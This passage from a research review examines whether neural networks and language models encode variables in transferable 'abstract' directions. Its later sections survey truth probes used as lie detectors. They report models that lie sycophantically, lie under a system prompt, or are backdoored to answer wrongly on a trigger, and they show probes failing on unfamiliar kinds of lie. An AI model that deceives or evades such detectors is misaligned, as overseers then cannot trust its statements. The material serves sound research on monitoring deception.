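Probes can reach 94 percent with a mean cosine of only about 0.2 because they learn from many words. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each word, so if all the concept vectors have the same length, the average of 40 has a cosine of about 0.43 with the vector of a new word pair. This is one reason decoders trained on more conditions tend to transfer better. The test is also fairly easy, because both halves consist of common words in the same two languages. Yang and colleagues modified a model that had already finished training, so the experiment supports their result about nonlinear functions but does not test their account of learning.

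### Learning to predict tokens

Language models first learn to predict the next token, without being told which variables lie behind the text. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on artificial data whose underlying variables they knew. Five hidden processes ran side by side, and each produced a symbol at every step. Each combination of five symbols had its own token, 432 in all. The transformer saw only these tokens, and nothing in them showed that each stood for five separate symbols.

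To predict well, the transformer has to track what the past tokens reveal about the five hidden processes. It could track all combinations of their states jointly, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions because each process has a three-dimensional state. It could also track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total. Shai and colleagues call this a factored representation. It loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that an observer who has seen the tokens learns nothing about one process by learning the state of another.

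After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the residual stream, close to the 10 predicted for the factored representation and far below the 135 predicted for the joint one. The directions used for different processes were nearly at right angles. A larger model with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint representation, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. The transformers' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the missing information. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' simple network can have a nearly perfect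 shared direction early in training and a stronger interaction later.

These experiments measured dimensions and overlap but did not test decoders on held-out conditions. If the contributions of the five processes add up, a decoder for one of them should transfer across the states of the others. But the 5 percent of variance outside the main dimensions could still affect transfer. In the three-neuron example, an interaction that accounts for 5 percent of the variance between the means lowers the cosine for context from 1 to 0.81. The models were also tiny by current standards, and most sequences were only eight tokens long.

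### The same performance with different codes

Two learners may perform a task equally well but represent different variables in an abstract format. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes two monkeys that had to look at one of two targets. A cue signaled whether to stay with their previous choice or shift to the other target. Each rule had two cues, a rectangle and a square.

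While the cue was on the screen, the first monkey's prefrontal cortex represented the cue's shape in an abstract format. Decoders could also read the rule, but its CCGP was at chance. In the second monkey, the rule was abstract and the shape was not. This difference led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' behaviour, and they found that reaction times depended on the shape in the first monkey and on the rule in the second.

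They then trained 80 recurrent networks on the same task and stopped each one when it reached 90 percent correct. Networks that needed more training had a higher CCGP for the rule relative to the shape (the correlation between the amount of training and the advantage of shape over rule was −0.48). The networks never had to report the shape. Their abstract code for it came from the inputs, which represented shape and colour separately, and the random initial weights preserved this structure. Networks that learned quickly reached 90 percent correct while much of this structure remained.

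The amount of training may explain the difference between the monkeys, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not vary it themselves. Each network trained for as long as it needed, so the slow learners may have differed from the fast ones in other ways from the start.

### Variables that no objective required

The training experiments suggest that when many of a network's outputs depend on a variable in a consistent way, training tends to give that variable a shared coding direction, which should let a probe for it transfer to new conditions. If no objective required the variable, the probe may fail to transfer even when the variable is as easy to decode as primality was in the digit network. Johnston and Fusi likewise expect that if an animal learns tasks that use three of five stimulus variables, its brain will represent all five, but only those three in a strongly abstract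 format.

The growth equation of Yang and colleagues can explain one exception, the leftover code for shape. If the targets depend only on colour, y is zero for shape and for its interaction with colour, so neither contribution grows. The code for shape keeps the format it got from the inputs through the initial weights. It transfers if and only if the inputs already had a consistent direction for shape, so knowing the training objective is not enough to rule out transfer.

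This reasoning is much harder to apply to truth or intent in a language model, because nobody knows how the model's objectives depend on them. To predict text, a model has to anticipate what a writer will say, whether or not it is true. If truth still affected predictions on many topics in a similar way, as the five variables affected all the tasks with flat boundaries, a shared direction would be likely. But knowing which geographical statements are true might help with very different predictions than knowing which medical statements are true. The predictions would then resemble the grid tasks, and the theory would give no reason to expect one direction for both topics. An intention to deceive could likewise have one code or several, and training after the prediction stage could change the codes. The toy experiments can't settle which case holds, because their designers chose both the variables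 and how the tasks depended on them.

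## Language models given a neuroscience reversal task

A pretrained language model's representations are formed by training on text, before it is given a laboratory task. The experimenters choose the variables, as in the toy experiments, but don't control how the model came to represent them. Zeng and Wang gave language models the reversal task that the epilepsy patients had performed and measured CCGP and PS on the models' activations. Of the studies that compute these measures on language models, theirs follows a neuroscience experiment most closely.

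### The task as text

Four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru", replace the patients' four images. The responses are "left" and "right", and a correct response earns $25 or $5. As in the patients' task, every unannounced switch between the two hidden contexts reverses all four correct responses. A session has 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials, and every session uses new words.

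The model receives the session as text, with one line per trial giving the word, the response and the outcome. Zeng and Wang add the next word and compare the model's scores for "left" and "right" as the next token. They then complete the line with the correct response and its reward, whatever the model chose, so the history never contains a mistake or a $0. After a switch, a person sees a response fail, but the model is shown a line that pairs "baf" with "right" after many that paired it with "left".

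With only two responses, both kinds of feedback carry the same information, but the model never has to recover from its own errors. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows why this might matter. It tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a simpler task with one reversal. When Centaur had to generate its own choices, it shifted only weakly away from the option that was no longer rewarded, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

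As with the patients, the informative trial after a switch is the next one whose word differs from the first trial's. A model that relearns each word separately will give the old answer on that trial. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if its pooled accuracy on these trials was significantly above chance. They excluded sessions in which the model had not learned the answers by the end of the blocks.

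This criterion is strict for such short sessions. With 12 switches, a model needs at least ten correct answers, and one that answers correctly three quarters of the time would meet the criterion in only 39 percent of sessions. The sessions "without inference" therefore probably include some with partial inference. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model represents the context as a separate variable. It could copy the answers for the other words from an earlier block in which "baf" went with "right".

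Zeng and Wang probed 11 open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and ran 30 sessions on each. Only 16.2 percent of the sessions showed inference, but the share rose steeply with model size. These models date from 2024, so that percentage is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Four newer proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better, but Zeng and Wang could test only their behaviour.

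People showed inference more often than the models, but they had to pass a stricter filter, which removed 17 of 58 participants for an overall accuracy below 80 percent. In contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested except DeepSeek outperformed people on a card-sorting task with unannounced rule changes. That study counted correct answers over the whole task, so a model could score well without adapting to a rule change after a single example.

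### Context in sessions with inference

The eight combinations of word and context are also the eight combinations of context, response and reward. Zeng and Wang kept only the trials that the model answered correctly. They took activations at two places in each trial: just before the new word, and after it, when the model was about to answer. For the main analysis, they joined the activations of all the intermediate layers into one long vector. The averages for context were:

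| | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| **After the new word** | | |
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| **Before the new word** | | |
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| PS | 0.598 | 0.702 |

After the new word, CCGP was 0.090 higher and PS was 0.081 higher in the sessions with inference. Ordinary accuracy differed by more (0.133), so part of the gain in transfer may reflect a code that is easier to decode. But transfer also improved relative to ordinary accuracy. On held-out conditions, the decoder kept about a third of its advantage over chance in sessions without inference, compared with 46 percent in sessions with it.

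The differences were largest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP rose by 0.155 and ordinary accuracy by 0.180. In the middle third, ordinary accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. Decoders identified the words themselves almost perfectly at every depth, with or without inference.

Model size could explain some of these differences. Larger models showed inference more often, and ordinary accuracy for context also rose with size. Zeng and Wang's permutation test shuffles the inference labels across all sessions, which mixes large models with small ones. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would separate the effect of inference from that of size.

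The 16 splits may also partly explain the low CCGP values after the new word. In 12 of them, the analyst holds out a different word in each context, for example "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2. The training data then contain "baf" only in context 2, so a decoder that relies on the word will assign the held-out "baf" trials to the wrong context. If the activations encoded only the word, the decoder would score 0 in these 12 splits and 0.5 in the other four, for an average of 0.125. CCGP was 0.29 in the models' lower layers, which encode the word strongly and context hardly at all. The support vector machine did not make this error on the noiseless cube, but a classifier trained on real activations may when the code for the word is much stronger than the code for context.

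Two other results from the same study support this explanation. When Zeng and Wang tested a context decoder on words that were missing from its training in both contexts, CCGP was 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it. CCGP in the original analysis also rose when they removed the directions that encode the word, response and reward, but not when they removed the same number of random directions. The geometric null model doesn't reveal the problem because it also scrambles the code for the word, which keeps its average near 0.5. The code for context is therefore probably more general than a CCGP of 0.576 or 0.666 suggests, and the groups still differ.

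### A readable context without inference

Zeng and Wang conclude that abstract geometry supports inference. The models' CCGP for context before the new word does not fit this well, because it was already 0.884 in sessions without inference. But in the patients' hippocampus, decoders could read context only in sessions with inference. Zeng and Wang acknowledge the difference and suggest that the models have an advantage because the whole history stays in the text.

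A model might represent the context well for most of a block and still be slow to update it after a switch. The geometric scores average over correct trials from the whole session, while the classification of sessions depends on one trial per switch. One could train a decoder on trials from the middle of blocks and test it on the informative trial after each switch. This would show whether a model that answers wrongly still represents the old context, or represents the new one but fails to use it.

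CCGP also probably does not measure transfer before the new word. Zeng and Wang appear to label each condition by the response and reward of the current trial, which depend on a word the model has not yet read. If so, the held-out conditions differ from the training conditions only in later events, and CCGP should be about the same as ordinary accuracy. In the table, the two differ by no more than about 0.01. PS has a similar problem. Without sampling noise, the four conditions of a context would have the same mean, so PS mainly reflects the size of the difference between contexts relative to that noise. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the period before the image in terms of the previous trial's action and reward.

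The high scores therefore show that the models tracked the context, but not that the code was abstract. Whether or not it was abstract, tracking the context was not enough for inference.

Errors within the sessions with inference provide more specific evidence, because the geometry for context was weaker on error trials, especially by PS. But many of these errors occur on the first trial after a switch, where accuracy was close to zero. The context has changed by then, but the text does not yet show it, so a decoder that correctly reads the context the model represents will be scored as wrong. Comparing correct and error trials is therefore informative only if those first trials are excluded, as Bernardi and colleagues did in their comparison.

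### Training on the task

To test whether learning the task would change the geometry, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the open models on text from other sessions that used different words. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The models learned to predict the responses and outcomes, except on the first line after a switch, which is unpredictable.

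The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and accuracy on the first informative trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Ordinary accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.869, CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS from 0.481 to 0.638, with the largest gains in the middle and higher layers.

No part of this training rewarded parallel coding directions, so the more general code was a by-product. This agrees with results from the small transformers of Shai and colleagues, which learned factored representations from predicting tokens, and from the GPT-2-type networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained on many tasks. But the result does not show that the geometry produced the inference, because fine-tuning could have improved both separately. Zeng and Wang also used accuracy on the informative trials to choose which version of each model to keep.

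### A loss that makes coding directions parallel

Zeng and Wang therefore also changed the geometry directly and then measured behaviour. They trained the models with a loss called GeoStruct, which has no term for predicting text. It uses the activations at the new word, just before the answer, averaged within each of the eight conditions.

For context, the loss compares four difference vectors. One is the mean for context 1, "left" and $25 minus the mean for context 2, "left" and $25. The other three do the same for the remaining combinations of response and reward. Response and reward each have four difference vectors of their own. In outline, the loss is

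L = Σᵥ Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(dᵥᵢ, dᵥⱼ))

where v runs over context, response and reward, and dᵥᵢ is the difference vector for variable v in setting i of the other two variables. Each variable contributes six cosines, as in PS, but the pairing is fixed. If the three variables have distinct directions, the loss reaches zero when the eight means form the corners of a box, possibly a slanted one.

After this training, 43.2 percent of sessions showed inference, and accuracy on the first informative trial was 0.63 instead of 0.45. Accuracy rose by 0.206 when Zeng and Wang applied the loss to the higher layers and by 0.166 when they applied it to the middle layers, but the rise of 0.048 for the lower layers was not significant. These differences between layers are hard to explain by weight updates alone.

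The gain could still have come from the labels, because GeoStruct groups the activations by the true context and the correct response. If the activations carried neither, the difference vectors would be mostly noise and their cosines would be near zero. To reduce the loss, the model has to infer from the history which context applies and which response is correct. The true context is an annotation, since it never appears in the text, although Zeng and Wang describe the method as needing no additional annotations. A model that learns to represent the correct response just before answering may well answer better, even if its code for context is no more general than before.

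A better control than shuffling the labels would keep the true labels and drop the requirement of parallel directions, because shuffling removes the information and the geometry together. The same added matrices could be trained to make context and response decodable in each setting separately, with the directions free to differ between settings. If these models inferred the switch as often as the GeoStruct models, the information in the labels would be enough to explain the gain. If they inferred it much less often, despite equal ordinary decoding accuracy, that would suggest the shared direction contributes to the gain. Training a version without the response term would also help, since that term comes closest to teaching the answer.

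Comparing the two kinds of training gives no evidence that more parallel codes lead to more inference. PS reached about 0.87 in the higher layers when GeoStruct was applied to them, while the fine-tuned models averaged 0.638 over all layers. Yet the fine-tuned models showed inference far more often than the GeoStruct models. The comparison is rough because the PS values come from different sets of layers.

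Researchers can also test the claim by leaving the weights unchanged and pushing the activations along the context direction while the model reads a trial. If the model uses that direction, its answers should reverse for all four words. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) require that random directions not have the same effect, that a control direction have the opposite effect, and that researchers choose the layer and the strength of the push on separate data. The strength should also be a fixed fraction of the activation vector's length. In the models they examined, adding the raw concept vector amounted to between 12 and 27 percent of that length. Steering seemed to get stronger with model size under the usual procedure, but the trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected the units, the measure of success or the choice of layer and strength.

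### Other uses of the measures on language models

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, measured CCGP in older language models and tested it against tasks that were new to both the network and the decoder. They trained a recurrent network on 45 simple tasks, such as responding to the stronger or the weaker of two stimuli. A language model with fixed weights turned each task's written instruction into a list of numbers, which the recurrent network received along with the stimuli. Riveland and Pouget then gave the network instructions for five tasks it had never performed.

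The network was right 83 percent of the time on its first attempts when its instructions were processed by the largest version of SBERT, a model trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences. It was right 68 percent of the time with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word. A network given an arbitrary code for each task instead of an instruction was right 39 percent of the time.

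To measure CCGP, researchers might train a decoder to distinguish "respond to the stronger" from "respond to the weaker" when the relevant stimuli arrive through one sensory channel, then test it on the same distinction in the other channel. In the recurrent network, CCGP for the new tasks had a correlation of 0.61 with performance on them. In the language models, CCGP was low in all of GPT-2's own layers and jumped only in an added layer trained on the tasks, whereas it rose gradually through SBERT's intermediate layers.

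Zeng and Wang's models also learned to predict text, and their CCGP for context was modest until they trained on the task. In both studies, then, training on a family of tasks made the relevant variables transfer better. Model size was strongly related to inference in Zeng and Wang's models but helped GPT-2 only moderately. However, Riveland and Pouget compared just two sizes of GPT-2, both far smaller than Zeng and Wang's largest models. Riveland and Pouget's correlation between geometry and performance is also not causal evidence, since a clearer instruction could improve both.

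*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) used a different measure, comparing the distances between conditions in two systems. Models completing abstract patterns matched the task's structure best in their intermediate layers, and their geometry also resembled that of scalp electrical recordings from people. The study leaves open whether the underlying computations are the same. Zeng and Wang's description of the higher layers as "hippocampal-like" needs the same caution, because very different mechanisms can produce a similar arrangement of eight conditions.

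Researchers have also used PS on questions without a hidden rule. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses it to check whether the differences between a model's concepts stay the same across conditions. Values from such studies are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found a mean cosine of about 0.2 for pairs of languages in Gemma 4 E2B, much lower than Zeng and Wang's PS of 0.549 for context. But Yang and colleagues compared single word pairs in a fixed pairing, while Zeng and Wang averaged about 15 trials per condition and kept the best of 24 pairings. Despite the lower cosine, the language probes transferred far better than the context decoders.

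## Truth probes tested on unfamiliar kinds of lie

A lie detector needs a probe that can distinguish true statements from false ones on any subject, so its builders want to know whether a language model has one coding direction for truth or many. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2023, when probes that worked on plain statements failed on statements containing the word "not".

### The dispute over a truth direction

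Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Their probes transferred fairly well to topics missing from the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and then negated the test statements. Probes trained on other topics classified scientific facts with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.83, but their accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.41 on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 0.53 and 0.60. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different statements.

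Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that one such feature could be close association. Paris and France are closely associated in both "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that association no longer predicted the label. Probes trained on sentences of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" then classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. True and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

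Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with a formula for the activity a statement produces:

a = μ + τ·g + τ·p·h

Here μ is the average activity for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and h is a truth direction that reverses with negation. This has the same form as the three-neuron example, with truth in place of context and negation in place of value. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction g + h, but true and false negated statements differ along g − h. If g and h are perpendicular, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives the cosine between g + h and g − h as (|g|² − |h|²) / (|g|² + |h|²).

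Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, which let them estimate g separately, and it worked for both kinds on topics left out of the training. They also tested a detector built on g in role-playing scenarios, some of which gave Llama 3 8B a reason to lie. The detector classified 95 percent of the 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79 percent for ordinary logistic regression.

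The relative sizes of g and h change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. At layer 7, h accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and g for about 10 percent, which would make the cosine roughly −0.58. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, the two shares were equal, so the cosine would be 0. In the middle layers, g's share was larger than h's, and the probes transferred to negated statements.

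Poulis and colleagues also found a failure that choosing a later layer did not fix. They trained a probe to judge claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. When the list contained five cities, the probe's AUROC was only 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about whether the claims were true.

Other studies found little in common between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on every task but one still did much worse on the task left out. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. Results like these suggested that models have many separate codes for truth.

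### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right. A model may contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that do so in several domains but not all, and others that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain can combine all three kinds, so how well it transfers to other domains depends on the mixture.

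To test this, they assembled statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, consisting of judgements on whether a described action is wrong

The first four types have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements, and Ying and colleagues removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The false versions vary in form, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting "not".

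The sycophantic lies come from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Ying and colleagues first asked the model each question on its own and took its answer as its belief. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the same expert favours the model's original answer, and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

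Ying and colleagues call the other set of lies expectation-inverted. In these, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects a false statement, so a true one is labelled as the lie. Such a true statement is arguably a failure to follow instructions and not a lie, but the set can still help check whether a probe tracks literal truth or something closer to honesty towards the user.

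The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with logistic regression on the activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Within each domain, AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five types also transferred well to the other four (from definitional to empirical statements, for example, AUROC was 0.99). These transfer scores may be slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the kind of probe based on how well they transferred among these same five types. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

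Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types, which makes them inverted decoders. This is partly because the labels reverse, as they did for the patients' button presses, so a probe that learned to label true statements as lies will do the same on the five types. But if the instruction to pretend had left the model's code for literal truth unchanged, probes trained on the five types should have scored near 0 on the inverted set. They scored about 0.55, so the instruction must have changed the code too.

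Another possible explanation for the failure on sycophantic lies is less worrying: the expert persuaded the model, so its second answer was sincere. The model gave way more often when it had been less confident in its first answer, which fits this explanation. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they kept only answers the model had been confident about and, in a separate check, only answers that had been correct. However, a professor of physics could still have persuaded the model when it was confident.

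### Training on every domain at once

A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, and that probes transferred poorly to the two kinds of lie because their training had not identified it.

A general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. In the three-neuron example at d = 1, neuron 1 was such a direction for context, but a decoder could learn that neuron 3 is unreliable only from training data that included both values.

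Joint training can succeed even when domains share no code for truth, so its success is limited evidence for a shared code. Suppose a model has ten domains, and in each one true and false statements differ along a separate direction at right angles to the other nine. A probe trained on one domain then performs at chance in the rest. But the sum of the ten directions has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them. If the true and false means in every domain are ten standard deviations of noise apart, a probe along this sum has an AUROC of about 0.99 in all ten domains, even though the analyst made its direction by adding together ten unrelated codes.

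This can't be the whole explanation for Llama 3.3 70B, since probes do transfer between the five types of truth. It could explain how the joint probe handles the two kinds of lie, because its training data included examples of both. Its high scores on those lies are therefore ordinary decoding accuracy and do not predict how it would do on a new kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* tested this kind of generalization by leaving a whole domain out of training, and the results were poor. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

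### A cosine weighted by the data

Most of the probes in this study pointed in very different directions, with cosines near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly to each other's domains. Across all pairs, the plain cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC. A weighted version, which Ying and colleagues call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98 percent. They point to earlier work in neuroscience that used a related correction to compare the geometry of brain activity.

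For two probes with weights a and b, the weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. It records how much each coordinate varies there and how the coordinates vary together. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, this would be the ordinary cosine.

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For an activation x, the first probe's score is a·x and the second's is b·x. Across the test data, the covariance of these scores is aᵀΣb, and their variances are aᵀΣa and bᵀΣb. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient, which is the weighted cosine formula.

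A small example shows how far the two cosines can differ. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their plain cosine is 1/10, so most researchers would call them nearly orthogonal. If the three coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a variance of 100 in the test data while the other two have a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92. The probes rank the examples in almost the same order because their weights differ only on the coordinates that vary little. The activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 coordinates, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations in their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 dimensions, so probes can have very different weights and still rank the examples similarly.

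The close match with AUROC follows almost directly. Suppose the test domain has equal numbers of true and false statements, and its own probe separates them so well that its scores amount to the labels. The weighted cosine ρ is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the correct answers. If those scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes,

AUROC = Φ( √2 · ρ / √(1 − ρ²) )

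| Weighted cosine ρ | −0.38 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

This is close to a straight line over most of its range, which would account for the linear relationship that Ying and colleagues report and leave for future work to explain. Unlike a plain cosine, which is the same in both directions, the weighted version also allows transfer to be better in one direction than the other, because each test domain has its own Σ.

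However, a developer can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, because calculating it takes activations from the new domain for Σ and labelled examples to train the second probe. With those labelled examples, the developer could measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for interpreting published results. For instance, the low cosines in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* are weak evidence that correct answers have separate codes on different tasks. The failed transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the choice of cosine.

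### Removing directions one at a time

To find directions of differing generality, Ying and colleagues first trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. After five rounds, they had five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading.

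They then removed further directions shared by groups of domains and trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in others. Bürger and colleagues had found a similar result on a smaller scale. After they deleted both g and h, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues deleted everything a linear probe could use to read one type of truth, then retrained the probes for the other types. Each retrained probe was as accurate as before on its own type, but it now transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on which type had been deleted. The researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six types.

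The experiments show convincingly that a linear probe has many ways to separate the labels, but they give weaker evidence about what the narrow directions represent. For example, any regularity in how Gemini 3 Pro writes false statements about fiction would produce a direction that works only for fiction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements may contain such spurious features.

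### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that developers make from them through further training (post-training). Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

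Post-training can therefore change whether a probe transfers, so a test on a base model is weak evidence about the chat model that people use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in two Qwen models it appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights much more strongly. Even the base models' 0.74 is far below the 0.95 that probes reached within a domain.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Experiments in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) count against a close link between the geometry and sycophancy. Pandey trained two models to be less sycophantic, reducing the behaviour by 93 percent in one and 46 percent in the other, but the transfer of probes between sycophancy and factual falsehood changed by no more than 0.05 AUROC in either.

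Pandey also questions whether different directions imply different mechanisms. In twelve open models, many of the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) responded most strongly to both false statements and users' false opinions, with a median overlap of 67 percent between the two sets of top heads. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophantic answers rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same. For opinions on contested questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but their output lay along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. One mechanism can therefore produce several directions, and a probe for one may miss the others.

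The two studies measure different things and call both sycophancy. Pandey took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and compared users who were wrong with users who were right. This comparison is close to asking whether a statement is false. Ying and colleagues took activations during the reply and asked whether the model was contradicting its own earlier answer. A model could have a widely shared code for the user being wrong, but a much less general one for saying something it would otherwise reject.

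### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe that transfers across all domains may be detecting something the model never uses. To check this, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

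These effects are small, and they mostly changed the model's confidence without reversing its answers. The test also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from sets of factual statements, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. The sycophancy-specific direction did even worse than the general one. The result fits the possibility that the general direction is a sum of narrower ones and that the model uses only the narrower ones. It does not rule out a role for the general direction when a model lies, because none of the questions gave the model a reason to lie.

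Marks and Tegmark obtained much larger effects by shifting activations so that the model would treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in a false statement as it normally is in a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction between the average activations for false and true statements scored 0.85. A direction found by logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.33, even though the two probes were about equally accurate. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't show which direction the model relies on.

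A successful intervention doesn't establish what the direction represents either. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text that was neither true nor false and varied only in how probable its last word was. It was a poor classifier of truth overall, but it scored 0.70 in the same test. In the Spanish translations they used for testing, true statements were also much more probable than false ones. Their statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so even the better directions might represent "commonly believed" rather than "true".

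### Lies that models produced themselves

In most of these datasets, the experimenters wrote the false statements. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, instead contains lies and honest replies from four open models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's seven settings. In one, a system prompt tells the model to be deceptive about a fact. In the other, the models have been trained to answer wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a time in the afternoon.

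Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, note that detectors that work in one setting of the benchmark often fail in another, particularly when the transcript alone does not give the lie away. They trained probes on other lies and tested them on four of the settings with Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model, with those of a probe trained within each setting for comparison:

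| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

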